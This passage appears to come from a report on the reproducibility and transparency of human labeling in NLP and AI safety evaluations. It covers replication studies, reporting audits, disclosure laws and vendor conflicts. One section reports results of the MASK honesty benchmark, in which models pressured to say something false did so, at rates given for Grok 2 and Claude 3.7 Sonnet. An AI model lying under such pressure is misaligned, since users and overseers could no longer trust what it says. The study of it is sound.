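The main conclusions roughly held. In both studies, for example, the program was right more often about omissions than about additions, though the gap shrank from 34 percentage points to 12. But the original labelers judged more than one in three of the program's omission warnings correct, while the new labelers judged one in seven correct, a large difference for anyone deciding whether to trust those warnings.

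The reasons labelers chose from the list explain most of this difference. In 132 passages, the original labelers thought the translation left out only something trivial or easy to infer, and they called 107 of these (81%) wrong. The new labelers put 110 passages in the same group but called only 7 (6%) wrong. The two pairs noticed trivial omissions about equally often but disagreed about whether a trivial omission is an error. If only omissions of important information count, the program was right 18.7% of the time in the original study and 13.1% in the replication, which narrows the gap from 22 points to less than 6.

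Labelers had to decide whether a trivial omission made a translation wrong, and safety labelers face the same kind of decision when an answer is only slightly harmful. If the form had asked only whether the translation was right or wrong, nobody could have traced the disagreement to trivial omissions. The agreement rates did not reveal the problem either. On the right-or-wrong question, chance-corrected agreement between labelers was 0.53 in the original study and 0.60 in the replication.

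Each study had two labelers, so the cause could just as well be one unusually strict person as the labelers' dialect or field of study.

### Two replications with opposite results

A single replication can also mislead. *ReproHum #0087-01* (Loakman and Lin, 2024) repeated an evaluation in which three labelers ranked explanations of why a claim was true or false. For each claim, they compared one explanation written by a human and two by computer programs, and ranked them by how well each covered the important points.

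Loakman and Lin knew little about the original labelers except that they were colleagues of the original authors, had experience with fact-checking, and weren't all native English speakers. Loakman and Lin recruited three doctoral students with similar experience. A group at Peking University also replicated the evaluation, and *The 2024 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) compares the results. In the table, 1 is the best possible average rank.

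| Explanation | Original | Loakman and Lin | Peking University |
|---|---|---|---|
| By a human | 1.48 | 1.58 | 2.18 |
| By the more complex program | 1.68 | 1.83 | 1.62 |
| By the simpler program | 1.89 | 2.03 | 1.93 |

Loakman and Lin's labelers ranked the explanations in the same order as the original labelers, while the Peking group's labelers ranked the human explanations last. With only three labelers, one person's taste can change the order. Even one of Loakman and Lin's three preferred the more complex program's explanations to the human ones.

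The original figures were also in some doubt. Both groups recalculated the averages from the raw answers, but neither got the published numbers, and their results didn't match each other. Loakman and Lin's figures differed from the published ones by only 0.01, perhaps because they used a slightly different set of claims. Some of the original labelers had rated about twice as many items as others, and some answers were missing.

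### The latest rounds of replications

The ReproHum groups report their results at ReproNLP, a series of events open to anyone who wants to replicate an evaluation of language software. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) covers eight replications of six evaluations and measures success in three ways.

One measure is the share of rankings that held. Programs are ranked in pairs, so an evaluation of three programs has three rankings, and a ranking holds if the same program wins again. Another measure is variation, which is roughly the spread of a program's scores across the studies as a percentage of their average, corrected for the small number of studies. Belz and colleagues call variation up to about 10% good, up to about 30% medium, and anything higher poor. They also calculate how strongly two studies' scores correlate,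 which in this round led to much the same conclusions as the rankings.

| What labelers judged | Labelers per study | Average variation | Rankings that held |
|---|---|---|---|
| How informative summaries are | 7 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Whether paraphrases keep the meaning | 120 (original number unknown) | 4 | 6 of 6 in both replications |
| Readability of questions and answers about children's stories | 5 | 26 | 3 of 3 |
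| Whether rewritten sentences keep the meaning | 6 | 30 | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 34 | 1 of 1 in one replication, 0 of 1 in the other |
| Whether scientific definitions contain errors | 2 | 59 | 1 of 3 |

Across the eight replications, 29 of 41 rankings held, or 71%. Flipping a coin for each pair would uphold about half.

The evaluation of scientific definitions most resembles a safety test, because labelers gave yes-or-no answers about whether a text contained something wrong. In the original study, both labelers found errors in 16% of one program's definitions, 33% of another's and 67% of a third's. The corresponding figures for the new pair of labelers in the replication were 57%, 51% and 54%, so the large differences between the programs almost disappeared. Belz and colleagues then gave the task to language models, which ranked the programs as the original labelers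 had. They therefore think the original result is more likely to be right, but add that this doesn't mean the replication was careless.

*ReproHum #0669-08* (Onderková, Lango and colleagues, 2025) repeated a human evaluation of rewritten sentences. The original paper gave its scores only in a bar chart, so the team had to estimate them by counting pixels in order to compare the results. They had imitated the original conditions closely, but the program that the original labelers rated best came last in the repeat.

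Rankings can hold even when the scores change a lot. The original labelers of the children's questions gave three sources average readability scores of 4.71, 4.08 and 4.95 out of 5. The new labelers gave lower scores of 3.85, 3.14 and 4.38, but the order was the same. In the 2024 round, two researchers had originally counted 121 repetitions in texts by six versions of a program. The new labelers counted 283, but 11 of the 15 pairwise rankings held. Similarly, a claim that one chatbot is safer than another would be more likely to hold with new labelers than a claim that 4% of a chatbot's answers are harmful.

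The project also repeated part of an evaluation of DExperts, a method for steering language models, for example away from toxic text. The replication described in *ReproHum #0927-3* covered toxicity, relevance to the topic and fluency. Belz and Thomson give results only for fluency, where two of the four original findings held in each replication. The other two were comparisons in which the original labelers had most often called the texts equally fluent. They had chosen a tie in 33 to 40% of cases, depending on the comparison, while the new labelers did so in 19 to 23% in one replication and 28 to 32% in the other. Similar differences in how readily labelers choose a middle option would affect safety tests that include an "Unsure" option.

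Between 2023 and 2025, the project published results for 26 kinds of judgment. Variation was below 10 for eight of them, between 10 and 30 for 13, and above 30 for five. Evaluations with more labelers tended to vary less. Comparisons also varied less than separate ratings, averaging 16 against 23. Evaluations in which labelers counted things themselves varied most. These are only tendencies, because the studies differed in many ways at once.

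All these evaluations came from papers whose authors had agreed to help. Nobody knows what the results would have been for papers whose authors did not reply. That may not change, since the project's funding ended in May 2024, nobody outside the project took part in the 2025 round, and Belz and colleagues expect that round to be the last.

### What 1,603 papers report about their labelers

Replications are too expensive to run on every paper, but researchers can check many papers for the details that a replication would need. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, did this for 2,667 labeling tasks in 1,603 papers, published from 2018 to 2025 at conferences and in a journal of the ACL. They counted tasks separately because one paper may use different labelers and instructions for different tasks. For each task, they calculated a reporting score:

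reporting score = number of details reported / number of details that apply

A paper's score is the share of applicable details it reports, so a paper that gives ten of 16 scores 0.63. Ten details always apply, including recruitment, training, pay, the number of labelers and the instructions. Others depend on the task. If one person labeled everything, the paper doesn't lose points for leaving out agreement between labelers. A paper on a subjective topic such as hate speech should also report the labelers' age, gender, country of birth, country of residence and political orientation.

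The score gives every detail the same weight, so the labelers' education counts as much as the instructions. A paper can therefore score fairly high and still leave out the details most needed to replicate it.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro read the papers and filled in a form with 26 categories for each task. To test it, 12 researchers had first labeled 72 tasks from 41 papers by hand. At least two of them read each paper and then agreed on the answers. Gemini matched the agreed answer 79.9% of the time, while two people working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.61 for Gemini and 0.59 for the people.

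This comparison slightly favors Gemini, because an agreed answer contains fewer mistakes than one person's answer. Gemini matched individual people's answers 74.8% of the time. The researchers had also dropped 20 of the original 61 papers, either because people couldn't agree on how many tasks a paper contained or because it had too many difficult ones. Gemini may do worse on papers like these, and the large audit didn't exclude them in the same way.

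Accuracy also varied by category. The table compares how often papers reported a detail with how often Gemini gave the agreed answer about it.

| Detail | Tasks for which papers reported it | Gemini matched the agreed answer |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers recruited labelers | 90.4% | 59.4% |
| Labelers' expertise | 86.5% | 53.1% |
| Number of items labeled | 86.0% | 57.8% |
| Instructions complete enough to repeat the task | 34.1% | 71.9% |
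| Labelers' language proficiency | 24.0% | 84.4% |
| Labelers' training | 18.7% | 87.5% |

Gemini was least accurate on the details that papers seem to report most often. Some of its mistakes wouldn't affect the reporting rates. If it calls crowdworkers "students", for example, that detail still counts as reported. The low rates for language proficiency and training are among the more trustworthy results.

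Even a correct recruitment entry may give little information, because the form has options for crowdworkers, authors, other groups and mixtures, but none for labeling vendors. The audit therefore can't show whether papers that use vendors report less than others.

Papers that used labels to evaluate a model were consistently more likely to leave out recruitment, pay, training and quality control than papers that used labels to build a dataset. This matters for safety research because a test of how often a chatbot gives harmful answers is a model evaluation.

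The true reporting rates across the field may be lower, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues found their papers by searching titles and abstracts for terms such as "human evaluation". That search favors papers that feature labeling prominently.

Other fields may also report less than language research does. In *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited*, Geiger, Cope and colleagues (2021) sampled papers that applied machine learning to subjects from biomedicine to the humanities, and had seven people check each paper against up to 15 questions. Many papers mentioned a new human-labeled dataset without specifying who had labeled it. Geiger and colleagues modeled their work on an earlier study of papers that used Twitter data. Among the Twitter papers with new human labels, about 75% gave some information about the labelers, 55% gave their number, 11% released the dataset, and none reported what crowdworkers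 earned. The ACL scored highest of all publishers in that earlier study.

Papers in all of these fields often omit details that a reader would need to recruit and instruct a similar team. The samples are mostly academic research, much of it on language and little on AI safety, so their percentages don't describe safety papers that use vendors. But they show that papers can be opaque even when no vendor is involved, since many researchers who found and instructed their own labelers didn't report how they did it.

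### The effect of a checklist

In 2022, the ACL introduced its Responsible NLP Checklist, which asks authors about their data, labeling and ethics. To test whether reporting improved afterwards, Kunilovskaya and colleagues fitted a trend to reporting scores from before 2022 and compared it with later years. Scores had risen steadily from 2018 to 2021. They showed a modest step up in 2022 and then rose more slowly than before, so the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

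Scores for model evaluations and dataset papers leveled off at about the same time, so a change in the mix of papers can't be the whole explanation. It could still have lowered the average, because evaluations report less and became more common after 2022. The checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading, since NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, had a similar one in 2021.

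The test relies on eight yearly averages and has no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the checklist. Reporting might have stalled sooner. A checklist can only prompt authors to publish details they have, which excludes anything that nobody recorded or that a vendor won't release.

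## Disclosure rules and the reasons given for withholding

The ACL's checklist, which brought no clear jump in reporting, is one of several attempts to get researchers and companies to describe their data. Others include longer forms that dataset creators fill in voluntarily and laws in the European Union and California. Nearly all are directed at the client, who may have to get the answers from a vendor.

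### Voluntary forms

In 2018, Bender and Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A data statement gives the labelers' age, gender, ethnicity, native language, social background and training, and the same details for the people who wrote the labeling guidelines. The details about the guideline writers are useful for safety labels, which often reproduce those writers' judgment. The original version has no heading for the guidelines themselves or for discarded labels.

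*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2021) introduced the datasheet, a form that includes questions about how a dataset's creators cleaned and labeled the data and whether they kept the raw version, but none about the labelers' backgrounds. Anthropic used this form for its red-teaming data.

CrowdWorkSheets, a form that Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, deals specifically with labeling and comes closest to what a replication needs. Dataset creators use it to report the exact instructions, how they selected labelers, whether they screened out any perspectives, and how labelers' individual judgments became the final labels. A client who received one merged label per chatbot answer would need the vendor's help to complete the last part.

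Partnership on AI's *Transparency Template*, a draft from a nonprofit coalition of companies and civil society groups, mostly covers how companies treat labelers. A company reports where its labelers live and what percentage came through a managed service. Its teams report whether they provide instructions and test them, and how labelers can contest rejected work. But a company could complete the template without publishing any instructions or the number of labels it discarded. It also reports locations for the company as a whole, so readers couldn't connect them to a particular dataset.

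Clients can also make honest mistakes on these forms. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that the people who label a dataset are best placed to describe how it was made, yet the forms usually go to the client. They interviewed 52 clients of sites such as Mechanical Turk and found that many had naive ideas about who their labelers were and what those labelers could do. Clients of a managed service may well know less, because they have even less contact with labelers.

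### What the laws require

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document where their training, testing and validation data came from, how they selected it, and how they curated it, for example by filtering. A voluntary code of practice adds a form that covers the methods and resources used to annotate the data. Regulators can request these documents, but the public can't.

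The public gets a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template for this summary sorts data by source, such as public datasets, licensed data, web crawls, user data and synthetic data. It has no field for who labeled the data or under what instructions, which helps explain why OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 could simply mention "human-generated text". Labels that a developer uses only to test a model's safety are outside the summary's scope.

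The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their documentation has to describe labeling procedures and data cleaning, including outlier detection. Article 25 requires a written agreement between the system's provider and its suppliers of tools, services or components, setting out the information the provider needs to comply. A labeling vendor probably counts as a supplier, so this rule would bind the vendor as well as its client. But the article protects trade secrets, and most of the chatbot studies discussed so far don't involve high-risk systems. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing these duties, until as late as December 2027 for hiring software.

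California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems for the public to post a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the types of labels, and whether they bought or licensed the data. The law counts testing as part of training, so it can cover safety tests that the developer runs. Developers also have to disclose data cleaning, but only cleaning "by the developer". If a vendor discarded a fifth of the labels before delivery, the developer could leave that out and still comply.

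| Instrument | Who labeled | Instructions | Filtering | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data statements (2018 version) | Backgrounds of labelers and guideline writers | No separate heading | No separate heading | Dataset creators |
| Datasheets | Role and pay | Part of a general description of labeling | Cleaning, and whether raw data survives | Dataset creators |
| CrowdWorkSheets | Selection and backgrounds | Exact text | How individual answers became final labels | Dataset creators |
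| Partnership on AI template | Locations and hiring arrangements, company-wide | Whether teams provide and test them | How labelers can contest rejections | Client |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Annotation resources, in the voluntary form | Annotation methods, in the voluntary form | Curation methods, for regulators | Model developer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No specific requirement | Labeling procedures | Data cleaning | System provider, with help from suppliers |
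| California's AB 2013 | Sources or owners of datasets | Types of labels only | Cleaning by the developer | Developer |

### Trade secrets

Companies have a serious commercial argument against disclosing more. Vendors compete on how they recruit, test and check labelers. A client's instructions contain thousands of decisions about how its chatbot should behave, which a competitor could quickly copy, and they may reveal the client's unreleased products. If companies had to disclose all this to publish a safety result, they might publish fewer results.

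This argument is strong for the full instructions but weak for most of the other missing details. A competitor would learn little from the number of labelers, the effective number of labelers, the agreement rate or the number of people the vendor removed. Even for the instructions, a company could publish only the rules behind a particular paper's labels, or let an outside auditor read the rest. OpenAI linked to its full labeling instructions for InstructGPT, though it had fewer competitors in 2022.

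Instructions are also hard to keep secret because every labeler on a project has to read them. The Scale AI and Surge AI leaks show how easily they can get out. A nondisclosure agreement still gives a company legal protection, but the company can't be sure that its competitors haven't seen the instructions.

xAI made the trade secret argument in court when it sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. AB 2013 requires far less than a scientist would need to replicate a study, so a ruling for xAI would make it very hard to require companies to disclose instructions or filtering.

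### Labelers' privacy

A person listed under an anonymous code may still be identifiable if the dataset contains enough other details. A person who labels remarks about religion or politics may not want an employer or a stranger to find out which ones they called harmless. The risk is greatest in small pools of labelers, but a Microsoft-led team showed that it is possible to describe a small pool without exposing anyone.

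*UPDESH* (Chitale, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) presents 9.5 million computer-generated training examples in 13 Indian languages and English. The researchers hired an outside company to have native speakers check 2,000 examples in five of the languages. The paper doesn't name the company, but it reports that the 15 labelers, 11 women and four men, came from eight Indian states. Seven were between 20 and 30, five between 31 and 40, and three between 41 and 50. Eight had an undergraduate degree and seven a postgraduate degree. They earned $2 per example.

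Publishing these details separately for each person would have been much riskier. Eight states, three age groups, two genders and two levels of education make 96 possible combinations for 15 people. Many labelers would have been the only person with their combination, so a colleague might have recognized them. The totals avoid this problem, but they leave out how the vendor chose the 15, whether it removed anyone, and how many people checked each language. An even split would mean three per language, so one strict labeler could noticeably change a language's score.

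Some studies need each labeler's individual answers, linked by a code. Google's DICES release shows that such data can be published with labelers' consent and broad demographic categories. Removing names doesn't always make the data anonymous under the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, because a code that the vendor can trace to a person generally remains personal data. This is a reason to ask for consent before the work starts.

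Scale AI can report on groups of contributors. In its announcement of Showdown, a leaderboard based on contributors' conversations with chatbots, Scale AI states that it can verify each contributor's country, education, profession, language and age, and that anyone can see rankings broken down by these categories. Privacy therefore can't be a general reason for vendors to withhold totals like the ones in the UPDESH paper.

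Whether vendors protect labelers' privacy is disputed. On October 27, 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) accuses the company of collecting huge amounts of personal data and forcing workers on its Outlier site through invasive biometric checks. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints also allege that Scale AI used advertising trackers and never answered workers' requests for their own data. Scale AI called the claims unfounded and inaccurate. No regulator had ruled on them when Rijo wrote.

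The people behind the complaints want information that Scale AI is allegedly withholding from them, so secrecy doesn't necessarily serve labelers' interests. Even if the complaints succeed, it won't follow that papers should publish more about labelers. The GDPR's right of access applies directly to the vendor, and content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria have used the law to get contracts and nondisclosure agreements that their employers had never given them.

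### Harmful examples

A research group can't responsibly publish everything its labelers read. A list of attacks that got chatbots to explain how to make weapons, with labels showing which answers were most dangerous, would help people who want to make weapons. Other material, such as depictions of child sexual abuse, is illegal to share.

A group that withholds the text of dangerous prompts and answers can often publish the rest of its data, because the danger is usually in the text. A row could read "item 4127, weapons, labeler 31, instructions version 6, harmful". From a file of such rows, outsiders could calculate agreement and the effective number of labelers, run significance tests that account for who labeled each item, and see whether a new version of the instructions changed the share of answers labeled harmful. They couldn't check whether any label was right, but the group could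 let vetted researchers do so by reading the text on its own computers. The group might also have to remove some examples from the published instructions, since a good explanation of why a chemistry answer is dangerous can reveal the same harmful information.

How much text to withhold depends on the subject. Anthropic published its red-teaming conversations, so the risk doesn't always rule out publication.

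### Keeping test questions out of training

Publishing a test can ruin it, because a model that trains on the questions and answers can get a high score without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. Scale AI gave this reason in *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), where it promised not to publish the datasets behind its SEAL leaderboards, which rank language models. It also promised to test the expertise of the people who rated the answers.

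Keeping the questions private doesn't fully protect them, because to test a closed model, Scale AI has to send them to the developer's servers, where the developer can record them. By default, Scale therefore ranks a model only if its developer is seeing the questions for the first time. In 2024 it allowed exceptions for major launches, showing those models in gray with a warning. Scale Labs, the company's research site, still lists the first-time rule and describes a mix of private and open datasets.

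This rule makes a clean result hard to repeat. If Scale AI tests a developer's model in March and its successor in September, it can use new questions, which may be harder or easier, or the old ones, which the developer may have seen. Outsiders can't repeat either test or check the answer key for mistakes. In 2024 Scale AI said it planned to have outside organizations help review its work, which could uncover mistakes without exposing the questions.

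The argument for secrecy applies only to the test itself, because a developer can't raise a model's score by training it on the number of labelers, their countries or the share of their work that reviewers rejected.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) presents an honesty test from a team at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which released 1,000 test items and withheld 500. Each item pressures a model to say something false, for example in a press statement. The researchers also ask the model about the same fact without pressure, and they count it as a lie if the answer under pressure contradicts the other one. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the items and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 27%.

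The held-back items can reveal whether a model has trained on the public ones, because it should then lie less often on those. For a model that lies about 30% of the time, chance alone could produce a gap of about five percentage points, so the check would miss mild cases. Ren and colleagues report combined results for all 1,500 items. Someone who runs the public items can estimate the private result from these, because the public items make up two thirds of the total:

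private rate = 3 × combined rate − 2 × public rate

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) makes it possible to try this for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The study reports an honesty score of 53.6%, compared with the original 55.1%, which counted every response except a lie as honest. If the newer study used the same definition and the 1,000 public items, the private score would be 58.1%. The 4.5-point gap between the public and private scores is small enough to be chance. No real gap is expected, because Meta released this model before MASK existed. The formula also magnifies any difference in how the two groups ran the test, so even a larger gap would only be a reason to investigate.

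Ren and colleagues describe much of the human work behind the items. Contributors had to pass a quiz and could complete only three tasks at first. Full-time employees reviewed the first group's work and later audited the reviewers, and independent auditors sampled 10% of the completed tasks to keep the error rate below 5%. The paper doesn't report how many contributors there were, where they lived or what they earned, though this information would not have exposed any private items.

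The paper does disclose that the researchers had a language model, o3-mini, screen the prompts, and that one criterion was that "the AI" must actually have given a deceptive response. The test therefore favors prompts that had already made some model lie, so Grok 2's 63% doesn't apply to similar situations in general. The paper doesn't identify "the AI", which could look worse than other models because the researchers chose prompts it had failed.

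### When a vendor ranks its customers

Scale AI's *2025 model awards* include a prize for the best safety model, which draws on leaderboards such as MASK. noyb lists Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google and Anthropic as Scale AI customers. Scale AI is therefore ranking developers that pay it for data, and one of them, Meta, owns almost half of the company.

A vendor could be tempted to choose questions that suit a good customer. But Bansal and Maini (2024) argue in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* that the rankings can be skewed even if everyone acts in good faith, because a model trained on certain labelers' answers learns what those labelers like, and the same people may later judge it. Maini also worked at DatologyAI, another training data company, so this criticism may also involve a conflict of interest.

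Bansal and Maini simulated two labeling vendors and used GPT-4o for all the labelers at one and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all those at the other. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set. GPT-4o and Claude then each compared the two trained models' answers to 805 new questions. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred it 39.1% of the time, a difference of almost 12 percentage points.

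They also calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude, and suggest that the two may judge differently. But both figures come from the same difference of 93 judgments, divided by different totals, so the gap between them doesn't show that the models judge differently. Without a neutral judge, the experiment can't show which model was biased. A vendor's labelers differ from each other more than copies of one model do, so the effect is probably smaller in practice.

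MASK is less vulnerable because its labelers don't choose the answers they prefer. Still, if the people who wrote its prompts also wrote training data for one of Scale AI's customers, that customer's model could have been trained on similar prompts. Scale AI could use persistent labeler identifiers to check for this overlap and publish the result. Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement", which would show which of the ranked companies are customers.

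### Terms to put in the contract

A client has the most influence over a vendor before signing a contract. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Sourcing of Data Enrichment Services* suggests how clients can protect workers at each stage of a labeling project, from choosing a vendor and running a pilot to checking quality and ending the work. Clients could use the same stages to secure the records that a replication needs. No published labeling contract seems to contain all of the terms below, but research groups have obtained some of them in practice.

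| Contract term | What it makes possible | Documented use |
|---|---|---|
| The same anonymous code for a labeler throughout the project | Calculating the effective number of labelers and tracking them in significance tests | Google received labeler codes from vendors for DICES |
| Every version of the instructions, with dates and rulings on hard cases | Matching each label to the rule behind it | No public example of a full history from a managed service |
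| Rejected and overwritten labels, with reasons | Telling cheats from dissenters | Rädsch and colleagues obtained outlines from before and after internal review, but through a software company |
| A random sample for trusted people to relabel | Measuring agreement between the vendor's labelers and another pool | OpenAI's auditors relabeled samples of its toxicity data |
| Permission to publish totals about the labelers | Recruiting a similar pool | Chitale and colleagues published such totals without naming the vendor |
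| Storage of records for a fixed period, and their transfer if the vendor closes | Answering questions years later | No public example |

The contracts behind these examples aren't public, so the vendors may have supplied the records without being required to. Even a contract that required a vendor to supply "rejected labels" could let it leave out the labels from everyone it banned halfway through, if the term covered only labels that failed a final check.

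The relabeled sample is the easiest term to secure because the client can do the work itself. If two trusted people each relabel the same 300 chatbot answers at three minutes per answer, the work takes 30 hours in total. Rejected labels are probably the hardest to secure, since they show how much bad work a vendor receives. Google can insist on getting them, but a university group with a few thousand dollars to spend may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

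### Language models as labelers

A research group could avoid these negotiations by having a language model do the labeling. The group can publish the model's exact version, the prompt and the settings, and others can then give new questions to the same labeler. This raises no privacy problem, and nobody has to recruit a similar pool of labelers. The MASK paper, for example, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the statements to be tested and the neutral questions about them, that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet established the facts, and that a person searched Google when the two models disagreed.

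But Anthropic retired Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, seven months after the paper appeared, so outsiders can no longer repeat those steps with the same model. A group can prevent this by using a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

Keeping a copy of a model doesn't explain where its judgments come from. A study that used OpenAI's o3 to judge harm could publish every prompt, but its results would still depend on the people who labeled o3's training data, and OpenAI has declined to describe them.

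Model labelers can also make mistakes that a simple agreement rate hides. Chitale and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same examples as their 15 labelers. It agreed with them 96 to 98% of the time on toxicity, but only 45 to 60% of the time on fluency and on whether a chatbot stayed in character. The toxicity figure may be weak evidence that GPT-4o could replace people in safety work, because the labelers flagged only one of 500 samples as problematic. If toxicity was equally rare, a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with them 99.8% of the time.

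MASK uses a language model to interpret the answers of the models it tests. To check this, Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand, and their final results matched the automated ones in 86.4% of cases. Even if this rate applied to every model, and all the errors made Grok 2 look worse and Claude 3.7 Sonnet look better, Grok 2 would still have lied more often, on about 49% of the items compared with about 40% for Claude. But errors of this size could easily reverse the one-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in the same test. Without the 150 human labels, readers couldn't tell which of these differences might be due to labeling errors.
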